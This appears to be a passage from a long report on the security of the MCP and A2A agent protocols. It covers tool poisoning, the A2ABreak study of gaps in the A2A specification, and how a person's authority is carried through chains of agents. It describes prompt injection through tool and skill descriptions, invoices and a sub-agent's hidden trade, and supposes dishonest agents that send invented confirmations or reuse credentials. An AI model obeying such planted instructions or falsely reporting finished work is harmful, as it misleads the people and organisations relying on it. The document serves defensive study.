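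Estimates of tool poisoning also vary. Padilla's tests flagged 47 of the 414 servers, or about 11%. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues that found it in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. Hasan's team analysed source code while Padilla tested running servers, so the two figures do not show that tool poisoning has become more common. To check whether servers changed their tools, Padilla compared two lists of each server's tools, taken either 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call. This check would miss a server that waited a week before making changes.

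Of the 464 servers in one of Padilla's scans, 193 had disappeared three days later. Any inventory of public servers therefore goes out of date quickly. Neither study covers local servers or those inside company networks.

### What the NSA recommends and what MCP has changed

The NSA makes nine recommendations:

1. Choose MCP projects that somebody still maintains, and audit their code where possible.
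2. Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, and filter outgoing connections.
3. Check every input against its schema, its expected range and the context of the task.
4. Run tools in sandboxes with as few privileges as possible.
5. Sign sensitive messages and make them expire.
6. Treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.
7. Log every call with its exact inputs and the identities involved.
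8. Keep an inventory of MCP software and patch known flaws.
9. Scan the organisation's own network for open or unauthorised servers.

Most of these measures use ordinary security software and do not require changes to MCP. Signing is harder because both ends have to support it. It also would not stop a poisoned description, since the attacker who wrote the description can sign it.

NSA (2026) announced the sheet on 20 May 2026, and the MCP project locked the release candidate for its July revision the next day. The revision addresses some of the agency's criticisms, but given the timing, it was not a response to them.

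| NSA criticism | July 2026 version | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can hijack sessions | Removes protocol sessions | Servers must protect their own handles |
| Servers can make requests of clients | Servers may only ask for input in reply to a client's call | A malicious server can still ask a misleading question |
| Authentication is optional | No change | A compliant server can be open to anyone |
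| MCP does not mandate token expiry or revocation | Ties a client's stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them | The changelog adds no mandatory expiry or revocation |
| Servers can change without new approval | Restricts how tool lists may vary | No rule on tool lists requires the client to ask again |
| Logs are poor or missing | Documents trace identifiers | Logging tool use is still a recommendation |
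| MCP cannot verify that messages are intact | Adds no message signatures | Protection depends on the encrypted connection |

The revision mainly improved sessions and server requests, which were part of the protocol's own design, and did much less about the behaviour of the people who write servers and the applications that use them.

### What a host can stop and what it cannot see

The maintainers reply that many of these duties belong outside the protocol. In the March post by Model Context Protocol, they argue that annotations can inform a decision but cannot enforce it. A developer who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should use network controls or a sandbox. They also argue that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. This is a good reason to give the host responsibility, because a server has no information about what else the user has connected.

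A host can deal with several of these failures. It can add its own prefix to each tool's name, which prevents direct collisions. It can store the descriptions a user approved and block any that change. It can run local servers in a sandbox and log every call it makes. Once an agent has read outside text, the host can require approval for any tool that could send data out. In the GitHub case, a similar rule could block writing to a public repository after the agent has read a private one.

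Such rules work only if the host can identify which tools read private data and which can send it elsewhere. For an unfamiliar server, the host gets that information from the server's developer, who may be untrustworthy. The host can treat every tool on that server as if it can do both, but then it will constantly ask the user for confirmation. According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes.

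In March 2026, most clients treated installing a server as the only sign of trust, and none showed annotations in their approval prompts. The closest thing to an annotation filter in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. An interest group is now working on annotations. Model Context Protocol's open questions include whether annotations should also cover tool responses and how they should relate to human approval.

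Other failures happen where no host can observe them. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, so the host cannot put it in a sandbox, inspect its code or track what happens to the data it receives. Even a careful host cannot protect a server from other callers. In the exposed customer system that Zhou and colleagues found, a stranger could connect directly and read the records without going through the company's agent. Only a login on the server, or a network barrier in front of it, would have stopped that.

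## How A2A connects one agent to another

With A2A, a client agent hands a whole task to a remote agent, often at another company, and the remote agent works out how to do it. The client sees the task's progress and, if it succeeds, a result. An MCP client, by contrast, at least knows which tool it called and what inputs it sent.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's purchasing agent needs a refrigerated lorry to carry vaccines from Lyon to Zurich. A haulier, Northway Freight, runs an agent on A2A version 1.0, and the purchasing agent has that agent's address.

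### Reading the Agent Card

The purchasing agent first fetches Northway's Agent Card, the file in which an A2A agent states its identity, skills, address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent to make one available. The card is usually at a fixed path on the agent's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, but a client can also get it from a registry or from its own settings. Cards are normally public, because a client has to read one before it can log in. An agent may offer a longer card to clients that have logged in.

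A shortened card for Northway might look like this, with capital letters in place of web addresses and cryptographic values:

```json
{
  "name": "Northway Freight Agent",
  "description": "Quotes and books road freight in Europe",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "provider": {"organization": "Northway Freight", "url": "COMPANY_ADDRESS"},
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "AGENT_ADDRESS", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
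  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": {"openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {"openIdConnectUrl": "LOGIN_ADDRESS"}}
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-chilled",
      "name": "Chilled freight booking",
      "description": "Books refrigerated lorries certified for medicines",
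      "tags": ["freight", "chilled"]
    }
  ],
  "signatures": [{"protected": "KEY_DETAILS", "signature": "SIGNATURE"}]
}
```

Northway wrote all of this about itself. A client can test some of it and has to take the rest on trust.

| Field | What the agent asserts | What a client can check |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `provider` | What the agent is for and who runs it | Nothing from an unsigned card alone |
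| `supportedInterfaces` | Where to send requests, and in which format | Whether the address answers and its certificate matches the domain |
| `capabilities` | Which optional protocol features it supports | Whether each feature works in use |
| `securitySchemes` | How to log in | Whether the login works |
| `skills` | What work it can do | Nothing before it hands over a task |

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data objects, marks an agent card's name, description and capabilities as required, but a valid card can omit the login schemes and the provider, which is the company that runs the agent.

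The skills matter most because clients use them to decide which agent gets the work. In *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide, Ghumare (2026) describes the examples in a skill entry as closer to product copy than to documentation. If a language model chooses the agent, a skill description could also contain hidden instructions for the model, like a poisoned tool description in MCP.

### Logging in and sending the job

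A card can list several addresses in order of preference, and the client uses the first one whose message format it supports. The client must state the protocol version in each request. Agents treat a request that omits it as version 0.3, the last version before 1.0.

The purchasing agent then needs a credential. MCP sets out a login procedure, but A2A leaves the client to obtain the credential outside the protocol, by whatever process the scheme on the card involves. The client attaches the credential to every request, and the remote agent MUST authenticate each one, which is stricter than MCP's SHOULD. However, the remote agent checks them against the requirements on its own card, and a card need not contain any.

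Northway also has to decide what the pharmacy chain may do. The specification requires an authorization check on every operation but lets each agent set its own rules. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the agent identity project AGNTCY, explains that a card can state separate permissions for each skill. Northway could let any customer ask for a quote and restrict bookings to customers with an account. But the specification's sample messages do not name a skill, so Northway's agent would have to infer from the message text which permission applies.

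A message has an identifier, a role and at least one part, which can be text, a file or structured data. The purchasing agent sends one sentence of text asking for a lorry kept at 2 to 8 °C on Tuesday. The message's role is `ROLE_USER`, the label for anything a client sends, so Northway's agent cannot determine from the role whether a person or a program wrote the sentence.

The remote agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For a booking, it creates a task with its own task ID and a context ID that groups it with related tasks.

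The April 2026 specification contradicts itself about when this reply should arrive. One passage requires the agent to send it immediately, while another makes the agent wait by default until the task has ended or paused. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and considers it the most likely cause of calls that time out at a gateway.

If the connection breaks while the purchasing agent waits, the agent may not be able to tell whether Northway received the request. Sending the message again could book a second lorry, because agents are allowed, but not required, to use the message's identifier to recognise a repeat. Version 1.0 added a safer way to recover. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, explains that a client that has lost its task IDs can now ask the agent for a list of its tasks.

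### From request to result

A task is always in one of nine states. In messages, each state name in the table begins with `TASK_STATE_`. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* briefly defines several of the states.

| State | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | Active | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| `WORKING` | Active | The agent is working on it |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | Interrupted | The agent needs more information |
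| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Interrupted | The agent needs a credential or an approval |
| `COMPLETED` | Final | The agent reports that it has finished |
| `FAILED` | Final | The task ended with an error |
| `CANCELED` | Final | The task stopped before completion |
| `REJECTED` | Final | The agent has decided not to do the task |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | Placeholder | The data format needs a value for "none of these" |

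Northway's agent starts work and finds that the request did not include the pallet's weight. It moves the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches a question. The purchasing agent sends a new message with the same task ID and the weight, and the work resumes. The purchasing agent may have looked the weight up or asked an employee, and the protocol doesn't require it to tell Northway which.

A task enters `AUTH_REQUIRED` when the agent needs permission to continue. Northway's agent, for example, might need access to the chain's customs account, or a person's approval before it cancels an earlier booking. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the credential is delivered outside A2A, and the agent may continue as soon as it receives it. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request to that agent.

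When the booking is done, Northway's agent attaches a PDF confirmation as the task's artifact, A2A's term for a result, and moves the task to `COMPLETED`. The task then accepts no more messages, so changing the date requires a new task in the same context.

`COMPLETED` is Northway's own report about its work. The purchasing agent has no evidence that a lorry will come, and would have to confirm the booking another way, for example by asking the warehouse that expects the driver.

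During a long task, the client can repeatedly ask for the task's state, keep a stream open, or register an address for notifications from the agent. A client that loses its stream can miss status messages, so the specification forbids relying on messages to deliver critical information.

### What a signed card proves

A card is also a target. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, explains that anyone who alters or replaces a card can send the client's requests to a different address or remove a login requirement. A2A lets publishers sign their cards to prevent this:

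1. The publisher removes the signature field and puts the rest of the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order do not matter.
2. The publisher computes a signature over this text with a private key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same form.
4. The client checks the signature against that text with the publisher's public key.

If anyone has changed even one character of Northway's address, the check fails. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this content.

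A card's signature identifies Northway as the publisher only if the client has good reason to link the signing key to Northway. A signature can include the web address of the public key used to check it, so an impostor could sign a card in Northway's name and direct clients to the impostor's own key. The specification allows clients to keep a store of keys they already trust, which would prevent this, but does not require it.

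The Linux Foundation presents signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". A signature from a trusted key proves who signed the card, but not that the card's claims are true. Northway could sign a card that advertises lorries certified for medicines when it has none. It could also replace the software behind the address without changing the card.

Agent Cards MAY include signatures, and clients SHOULD verify at least one before trusting a card, but A2A requires neither. In AG2's framework, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately.

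### Why agents keep their workings private

Northway has commercial reasons to want opaque execution, A2A's principle that agents can keep their workings private. It may have spent years on its pricing, and it may use a subcontractor it would rather not name. Opaque execution also lets it rebuild its agent without breaking its customers' software, as long as the new version still supports A2A.

Opacity also lets competitors connect their products without revealing their designs. Microsoft (2026) updated its agent framework for version 1.0 so that developers could call A2A agents from any vendor, including Microsoft's rivals on the protocol's steering committee.

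Because of this privacy, the client cannot check which model Northway's agent uses, whether the agent keeps a copy of the pharmacy's delivery addresses, or whether it did the work itself. The client cannot detect subcontracting from the identifiers either. Documentation from the software company MuleSoft describes an intermediary that gives its client one pair of task and context IDs and uses a second pair, which the client never sees, with the next agent.

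A company that hires a haulier in the ordinary way cannot see much of how the haulier works either. It relies on contracts, inspections and insurance, which can also cover agents. But a purchasing agent could find an unfamiliar haulier and send it data within seconds, before anyone has signed a contract.

A dishonest agent can also exploit the dialogue. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a rogue agent can adapt its approach and build false trust over several exchanges, while a malicious document has only one chance to mislead its reader. Unit 42 attributes the danger to agents' default trust in their collaborators and does not consider it a vulnerability in A2A itself.

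### How A2ABreak searched the specification for gaps

A gap in the specification can affect every agent that follows it, while a flaw in Northway's software affects Northway and its customers. In September 2026 researchers at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas published *A2ABreak*, which looks only for gaps in the specification. They assumed that everyone follows every MUST and SHOULD rule and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. They also assumed that the attacker is a properly authenticated client, remote agent or intermediary that sends only valid messages.

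The analysis had four stages:

1. A language model went through the specification twice, once for definitions and once for sentences containing words such as MUST or MAY. After merging the results and checking them against the text, the researchers had 929 statements.
2. They kept the 283 statements that described states or changes of state and built a finite-state machine from them. This is a model that lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Removing duplicates reduced it from 38 states and 245 transitions to 37 states and 76 transitions.
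3. A language model searched this machine for missing checks in five separate runs. It then tried to disprove each candidate by looking for an impossible step or a rule that already prevented the attack.
4. Three of the researchers reviewed the candidates that survived.

The five runs produced 17 different candidates, and the automated check rejected one. Of the remaining 16, the human reviewers confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were correct, a precision of 73.3%.

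| Stage | Weakness | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unverified skill claims | An agent wins work by advertising skills it lacks |
| Discovery | Gap in trust for signing keys | A client trusts a card because of a key it has no reason to trust |
| Starting a task | Contexts without owners | One client enters another client's conversation |
| Doing the task | Streams after revocation | A client keeps receiving updates after losing its access |
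| Doing the task | Results sent in pieces | The client assembles a result that is incomplete or altered |
| Doing the task | Simultaneous access | Conditions change between a permission check and the action |
| Doing the task | Unverified notification address | An agent sends updates to an address that is not the client's |
| Interruption | Growing permissions | A pause for authorization yields more access than the task needs |
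| Interruption | Identity lost between agents | Nobody can tell who asked for a credential |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for each other indefinitely |
| Interruption | No time limit on pauses | A paused task never ends |

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine and asked it for attacks under the same assumptions. Two runs produced nine candidates, all of which failed the checks, mainly because the specification already prohibited a step in the attack. This supports building an explicit model first, although the baseline had two runs and the approach with the state machine had five.

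*A2ABreak* also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of real weaknesses that a method finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 84.6% with a precision of 73.3% implies a recall of 100%. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's weaknesses, so that recall can only mean that the automated check did not discard any valid candidate. It does not show that A2A has only these 11 weaknesses.

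One complete run cost $40.97 in model fees, and the reviewers needed at most about 15 minutes to verify each finding. At that price, the project could repeat the analysis for every revision of the specification.

### Contexts without owners

Northway's agent may keep a history for each context so that the pharmacy chain doesn't have to repeat its addresses and agreed prices. The specification requires agents to check that a client may access a task, but the researchers found no equivalent rule for contexts. Without such a check, another authenticated customer who knew the chain's context ID could start a task in that context. The agent's reply might draw on the chain's private information. Anything that customer wrote could also remain in the history and distort the chain's later bookings.

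The size of this gap is debatable. The A2A Protocol specification requires authorization checks for operations that access "tasks and other resources", and a strict reader could include contexts among those resources. However, the detailed rules mention only tasks, and each agent decides who may see what. The researchers count a safeguard as missing when a specification requires an outcome without providing a mechanism. A reader who rejects that standard would probably count fewer than 11 weaknesses.

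The problem had already appeared in the project's official Python kit. A contributor who goes by amit-raut reported that version 0.3.25 accepted context IDs without checking who owned them. The report rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity, and the proposed fix was still open in May 2026.

*Reference Grafting in A2A*, a poster by Sakazi, Bruskin and Gelman at the DEF CON 34 security conference, described a related gap in a server that checked ownership only some of the time. The server refused a direct request for another client's task but loaded the same task when a new message referred to it, which disclosed the other client's data. A rule on context ownership would therefore have to cover every way of reaching the stored history.

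### Identity lost between agents

Each A2A agent authenticates only its immediate caller. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for the lorry, and the purchasing agent asks Northway's agent, which passes the paperwork to a customs broker's agent. The broker needs access to the chain's customs account, so its agent pauses the task with `AUTH_REQUIRED`. The request for access goes back through Northway's agent and the purchasing agent to the employee.

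The employee sees a request that appears to come from the purchasing agent. A2A has no standard field that identifies the broker or shows how many agents are involved, so the employee cannot tell whether the broker, Northway or someone else wants the access. The customs service that issues the credential cannot tell either.

A dishonest intermediary agent could keep and reuse any credential that passes through it. This risk is greatest where the parties have agreed to send credentials through A2A. The specification warns that every agent in the chain may then see them, and recommends binding each credential to the agent that requested it. The researchers object that the protocol never identifies that agent, so nobody can apply the recommendation across a chain. They propose a signed record of the original requester and the agents in between.

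### Skill claims that nobody verifies

A dishonest haulier's agent could advertise chilled transport for medicines, win the booking, copy the delivery details and return an invented confirmation. All its messages would be valid, so the protocol would report no error. If the purchasing agent passed the confirmation to a stock-planning agent, pharmacies might schedule appointments for vaccines that would never arrive.

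*A2ABreak* proposes that an outside body sign individual skill claims, and that clients check for this signature before delegating sensitive work. The pharmacy chain could then hold somebody responsible for a false claim. The researchers acknowledge that the signature would not cover what the agent does while running.

*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the introduction to the A2A project's code repository, lists a plan to investigate a `QuerySkill()` method that would let a client ask about an agent's skills dynamically. This could catch a card that is out of date, but it would do little about dishonesty if the agent itself supplied the answer.

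### How far the findings reach, and what has changed

The researchers analysed the text of version 1.0.0 and did not attack running agents, so their 11 findings show what the specification permits, not how many agents are exposed. They list as future work a test environment that could reproduce each finding. Northway may well already tie each context to one customer, in which case the context weakness would not affect it. Low adoption also limits the immediate harm. In the November explainer *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) counted only 5 of 22 AI firms using the protocol.

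For the context, identity and skill findings, the researchers also built formal models and used software to search them for violations. The software found a violation in each model with A2A's existing protections, and none once they added their proposed safeguard. These results make a reasoning error less likely. But the researchers based the models on their own reading of the specification, so a misreading would affect both the finding and its check.

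The human review has a similar limit because the three reviewers were also the study's first three authors. They overruled the automated check on four candidates, so their approval was not a formality. An outside panel could still have judged some candidates differently, especially on whether a general duty to check access already covers contexts.

The state machine may also contain errors. The researchers tested their method on 14 other protocols for which experts had already compiled state machines. It recovered 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions, with a language model judging which labels meant the same thing. It generated 804 transitions in total, partly because it included behaviour that the experts' diagrams left out. A missing transition in the A2A model could hide a weakness. Later checks would have to catch any impossible attacks suggested by wrong transitions.

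The researchers reported the context and identity findings, which they considered the most severe, to A2A's maintainers. The protocol's steering committee has replied, and the two sides are working on changes to the specification. *A2ABreak* gives no details of the reply and does not mention reporting the other nine findings. It is unclear whether any later revision of the specification includes the proposed changes.

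Some of the protection has come through software instead. In June, before the study appeared, WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) announced support for version 1.1.0 of the official Java SDK, which lets developers control which tasks each user can access. The announcement does not mention contexts.

A change to one kit protects only the agents that use it. The A2A project maintains kits for six programming languages and updates them on different schedules. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. If Northway builds its agent with the Java kit and the customs broker uses another, the pharmacy chain cannot assume that both agents perform the same checks.

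## Carrying a person's authority through a chain of agents

Suppose Maria, who organises events at a museum, asks the museum's assistant agent to pay a caterer's invoice for €2,400. The assistant uses A2A to hand the job to a bookkeeping agent, which an outside accounting firm runs for forty clients. The bookkeeping agent uses MCP to call a payment tool at the museum's bank. This sequence, from a person through one or more agents to the tool that carries out the request, is called a delegation chain.

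The bank's server receives the bookkeeping agent's access token and a tool call with a payee and an amount. If the token is valid, the bank knows that the accounting firm's agent may make payments. It cannot tell whether Maria, another of the firm's clients or nobody asked for this one. It does not know the task either, so a payment for a different invoice would look the same. If Maria set a limit of €2,400, the bank has no record of it.

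Both protocols have worked as designed. MCP binds the token to the bank's server, and A2A authenticates each agent's immediate caller, though *A2ABreak* found that A2A has no standard field for parties earlier in the chain. The assistant could add a note that Maria approved the payment, but without a signature the bank could not rule out that the bookkeeping agent wrote it.

### The confused deputy

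A confused deputy is a program that has a permission and uses it for someone who lacks that permission. The name comes from a case Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in the folder where a computer company kept its billing records. A customer without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

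The bookkeeping agent is in a similar position if its token covers the accounts of all forty clients. A florist who is also a client could ask it to pay a bill from the museum's account. If the agent complied, the florist would not need to steal a password or forge anything, because the bank would receive a valid token that permits the payment. The agent should check which client is asking, but the bank cannot verify that it did.

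Prompt injection makes language models especially easy to confuse in this way. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, describes a case that Unit 42 disclosed, in which a sub-agent hid a stock trade inside a routine response. The sub-agent didn't need permission to trade if the agent that read the response had it.

To prevent this, the bank would have to limit each call to actions that appear on three lists at once. With ∩ for the overlap between lists:

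permissions for the call = the person's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions ∩ what the task needs

The florist has no permissions on the museum's account, so the overlap is empty and the bank refuses. The remedies in the table let the bank check different parts of this formula.

| Remedy | What the bank can verify | Who has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass Maria's token on | That an authorization server gave Maria these permissions | Nobody beyond ordinary OAuth |
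| Exchange the token at each step | That an authorization server it trusts approved these permissions for this step | The agents that make the exchange and every authorization server involved |
| Name the user and the agent in the token | Whom the payment is for and which agent is calling, as the authorization server recorded them | The same parties, plus a bank server that reads the extra fields |
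| Give the agent a workload identity | Which program is calling and which organisation vouches for it | An identity system at the accounting firm that the bank trusts |

### Passing the token on

The easiest fix is for Maria to log in at the bank and for the assistant to send her token with the task. The bookkeeping agent then presents the token, and the bank finds Maria's name on it.

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The bank cannot tell whether the assistant, the bookkeeping agent or a thief sent it, and its log attributes every payment to Maria. The bookkeeping agent could also do anything else the token permits, such as reading the museum's payroll, until the token expires. Kolhe reports that in the Salesloft Drift breach, which compromised more than 700 organisations, OAuth tokens stayed active for months after the work had ended.

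NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026, says that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. It warns that this creates gaps in accountability, particularly for payments and health records, where an organisation may later have to prove who acted.

NIST also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that ties a token to a cryptographic key. The caller must prove with each request that it holds the key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. The bookkeeping agent cannot use it either, unless the assistant also hands over its key. DPoP therefore blocks token passing rather than making it safe. MCP's ban on forwarding tokens applies to MCP servers, not to an A2A agent earlier in the chain.

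### Exchanging the token for a narrower one

RFC 8693, the IETF's token exchange standard from 2020, lets an agent trade one token for another. If the museum, the accounting firm and the bank all used the same authorization server, the exchange could work like this:

1. Maria logs in, and the assistant receives a token that is valid only at the bookkeeping agent.
2. The assistant sends the bookkeeping agent the task with this token.
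3. The bookkeeping agent presents the token to the authorization server and asks for a new one, valid only at the bank's payment server.
4. The authorization server checks the first token, checks whether its policy lets this agent act for Maria, and issues the second token.
5. The bookkeeping agent calls the payment tool with the second token.

Each further agent repeats steps 3 and 4. Each token works at only one service, as in MCP.

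Token exchange does not automatically narrow the permissions. An agent can request fewer, but the authorization server's operator sets the policy and could carelessly issue a second token as broad as the first. OAuth permissions also tend to be coarse, so "may make payments" might cover any payee and any amount. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an agent request permission to pay one payee up to a stated sum, but the authorization server and the bank must both support the format.

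Cancelling a delegation is harder than granting it. If Maria changes her mind, revoking her first token may leave the later ones valid. *InterSAGE* lists unlimited chain length and the lack of cascading revocation among the causes of delegation abuse. Short-lived tokens reduce the risk, but a payment takes only seconds and can go through before they expire.

In practice the three organisations would probably run separate authorization servers, and the bank's would have no reason to accept a token from the museum's. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can get a token that the next organisation accepts. The agent exchanges its token at its own organisation's authorization server for a signed grant. It then presents the grant to the next organisation's authorization server, which issues its own access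 token.

Maria's request would cross two such boundaries, one between the museum and the accounting firm and one between the firm and the bank. The bank has to rely on the firm's report of what the museum confirmed, unless it also deals directly with the museum's authorization server. Organisations with a contract can arrange this trust in advance, but an agent dealing with a newly found supplier may have no such arrangement.

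### Naming both the user and the agent

Token exchange can produce two kinds of token. An impersonation token names only Maria, so the bank cannot tell that software is acting for her. A delegation token names Maria and the agent. Decoded, one for the catering payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "BANK_AUTHORIZATION_SERVER",
  "aud": "BANK_PAYMENT_SERVER",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
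    "sub": "bookkeeping-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "museum-assistant"}
  },
  "authorization_details": [
    {"type": "payment", "payee": "CATERER_ACCOUNT",
     "max_amount": "2400.00", "currency": "EUR"}
  ],
  "exp": 1796983200
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the server that may accept the token. `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using. The outer `act` is the agent making the current call, and the inner `act` is the agent before it in the chain. `authorization_details` holds the limits on the payment, and `exp` is the expiry time, here 10:00 UTC on 11 December 2026.

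The bank can use this token to check whether Maria may pay from the museum's account. It can also set stricter rules for agents, for example by letting Maria pay up to €10,000 herself but only €3,000 through an agent.

Under RFC 8693, the bank should base its decision on the main fields and the current agent, and treat the inner `act`, which records earlier agents, as information only. The bank can log the assistant's part in the payment but should not grant or refuse permission because of it. The agents do not sign their own entries, so the bank relies on the authorization server to record them correctly. A server that does not recognise `act` will normally ignore it and treat the call as Maria's own.

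*InterSAGE* calls OpenID Connect for Agents the most concrete proposed extension so far, because it defines standard fields for an agent's identity, its delegation chain and evidence about its software. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the authorization context through a chain of people and agents so that permissions shrink at each delegation.

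### Giving the software its own identity

A workload is a running piece of software, and a workload identity lets it prove which program it is. The best-known framework is SPIFFE, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When the bookkeeping agent starts, SPIRE checks how and where it is running, compares the results with a register of known programs, and issues a short-lived credential. The accounting firm no longer has to store a permanent key in a configuration file, where NIST says keys are often left unprotected.

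The bank can then verify that the call came from the firm's bookkeeping agent, but it learns nothing about Maria. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) points out that an agent may act for many users at the same time. The museum's request and the florist's would therefore carry the same workload identity.

For that reason, a workload identity works best together with a delegation token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines OAuth with WIMSE, an IETF architecture for workload identity. The draft, written by people at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, applies and extends existing standards and defines no new protocol.

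A program's name is weak evidence of what is running if someone can change the program behind it. The Coalition for Secure AI would tie each identity to facts such as the signature of the agent's current code and model, and check them at every critical operation. If an attacker replaced the model, the check should fail and the firm could isolate the agent. *InterSAGE* proposes separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the environment the agent runs in. An attacker who took over the accounting firm's systems could not then replace the code unnoticed. *InterSAGE* is only a design so far and leaves proofs and performance tests to later papers.

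These checks do not detect prompt injection, because an agent that has followed an instruction hidden in an invoice is still running the same code and the same model. Bu (2026) argued on the IETF WIMSE group's mailing list in June for separating the part of an agent that plans in natural language from the part that uses credentials. If an invoice misleads the planner, the other part still enforces a narrower policy. It could refuse a payee who is not on the museum's list, although it might not notice a wrong amount going to a listed payee.

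### The standards work so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, began work on the subject in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that sets no rules, and invited comments until 2 April. They asked how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a person, how to link an agent's identity to the human who approves its actions, and how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

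The paper lists MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE as relevant standards, but not A2A. The first project would focus on agents inside enterprises and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the museum manage its own assistant but help less with a chain that includes an unfamiliar company's agent.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST used these responses in its August post and concluded that existing identity standards are the foundation to build on. It found consumer agents harder to handle, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it apart from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, is looking at credentials that would bind an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

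According to the August post, the next in the series would cover principles for durable agent identity and authorization. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. The centre ultimately plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples, which would be voluntary for vendors.

The OpenID Foundation maintains the OpenID Connect login standard. Its white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), listed delegated authority among the complex long-term questions. In a response to a separate NIST inquiry in March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between the fine-grained control that people and agents expect and what identity systems have implemented. The foundation's AuthZEN specification gives software a common way to ask an outside policy service whether a request may proceed, but the answer still depends on the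 policy somebody has written.

The IETF has several drafts under way. One effort, Web Bot Auth, covers automated visitors to websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*).

| IETF work | What it would add | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining | Carries identity between organisations' authorization servers | In the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard in August 2026 (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) |
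| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Applies workload identity and OAuth to agents | Adopted by the WIMSE working group, whose own draft had replaced it by September 2026 (Kasselman and colleagues) |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries authorization context along a chain of calls | In development in August 2026 (NIST) |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets an application use a company login to obtain access to another application | Emerging standard in August 2026 (NIST) |
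| Web Bot Auth | Lets automated visitors prove their identity to websites | In development in October 2026 (Flanagan) |

Adoption by a working group means that the group has agreed to develop a draft, and the text can still change considerably.

Researchers disagree about whether extending existing standards is enough. *InterSAGE* argues that OAuth assumes a person authorising an application, whereas two agents need to authenticate each other. It also objects to relying on policies that a server evaluates during each call, because one mistaken edit could widen an agent's permissions. It proposes signing an upper limit on those permissions into the agent's credential, so that no later policy can exceed it. That is an advantage, but the museum, the accounting firm and the bank would all have to adopt a new system before Maria benefited. Extensions to OAuth are likely to reach them sooner because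 many organisations already run OAuth.

### When the chain is valid and the payment is wrong

Suppose every part of this works and the bank receives the token shown above. Two days earlier, Maria had cancelled the dessert and the caterer had sent a revised invoice for €1,900, but the assistant found the old one. The bookkeeping agent pays the right caterer €2,400, within the limit and before the token expires, so the museum overpays by €500.

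The mistake happened before the first exchange, when a language model turned Maria's sentence into a request for permission. The authorization server could check whether Maria was allowed to make such a payment, but not whether she intended this one. A forged invoice could do more damage if it led the assistant to request permission to pay a fraudster's account. The token would then list the fraudster as payee, and every later check would succeed.

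Tighter limits cannot cover conditions that Maria never stated. She may assume that the museum pays only if the food arrived, but the token has no such condition unless somebody added it and the bank had a way to check it.

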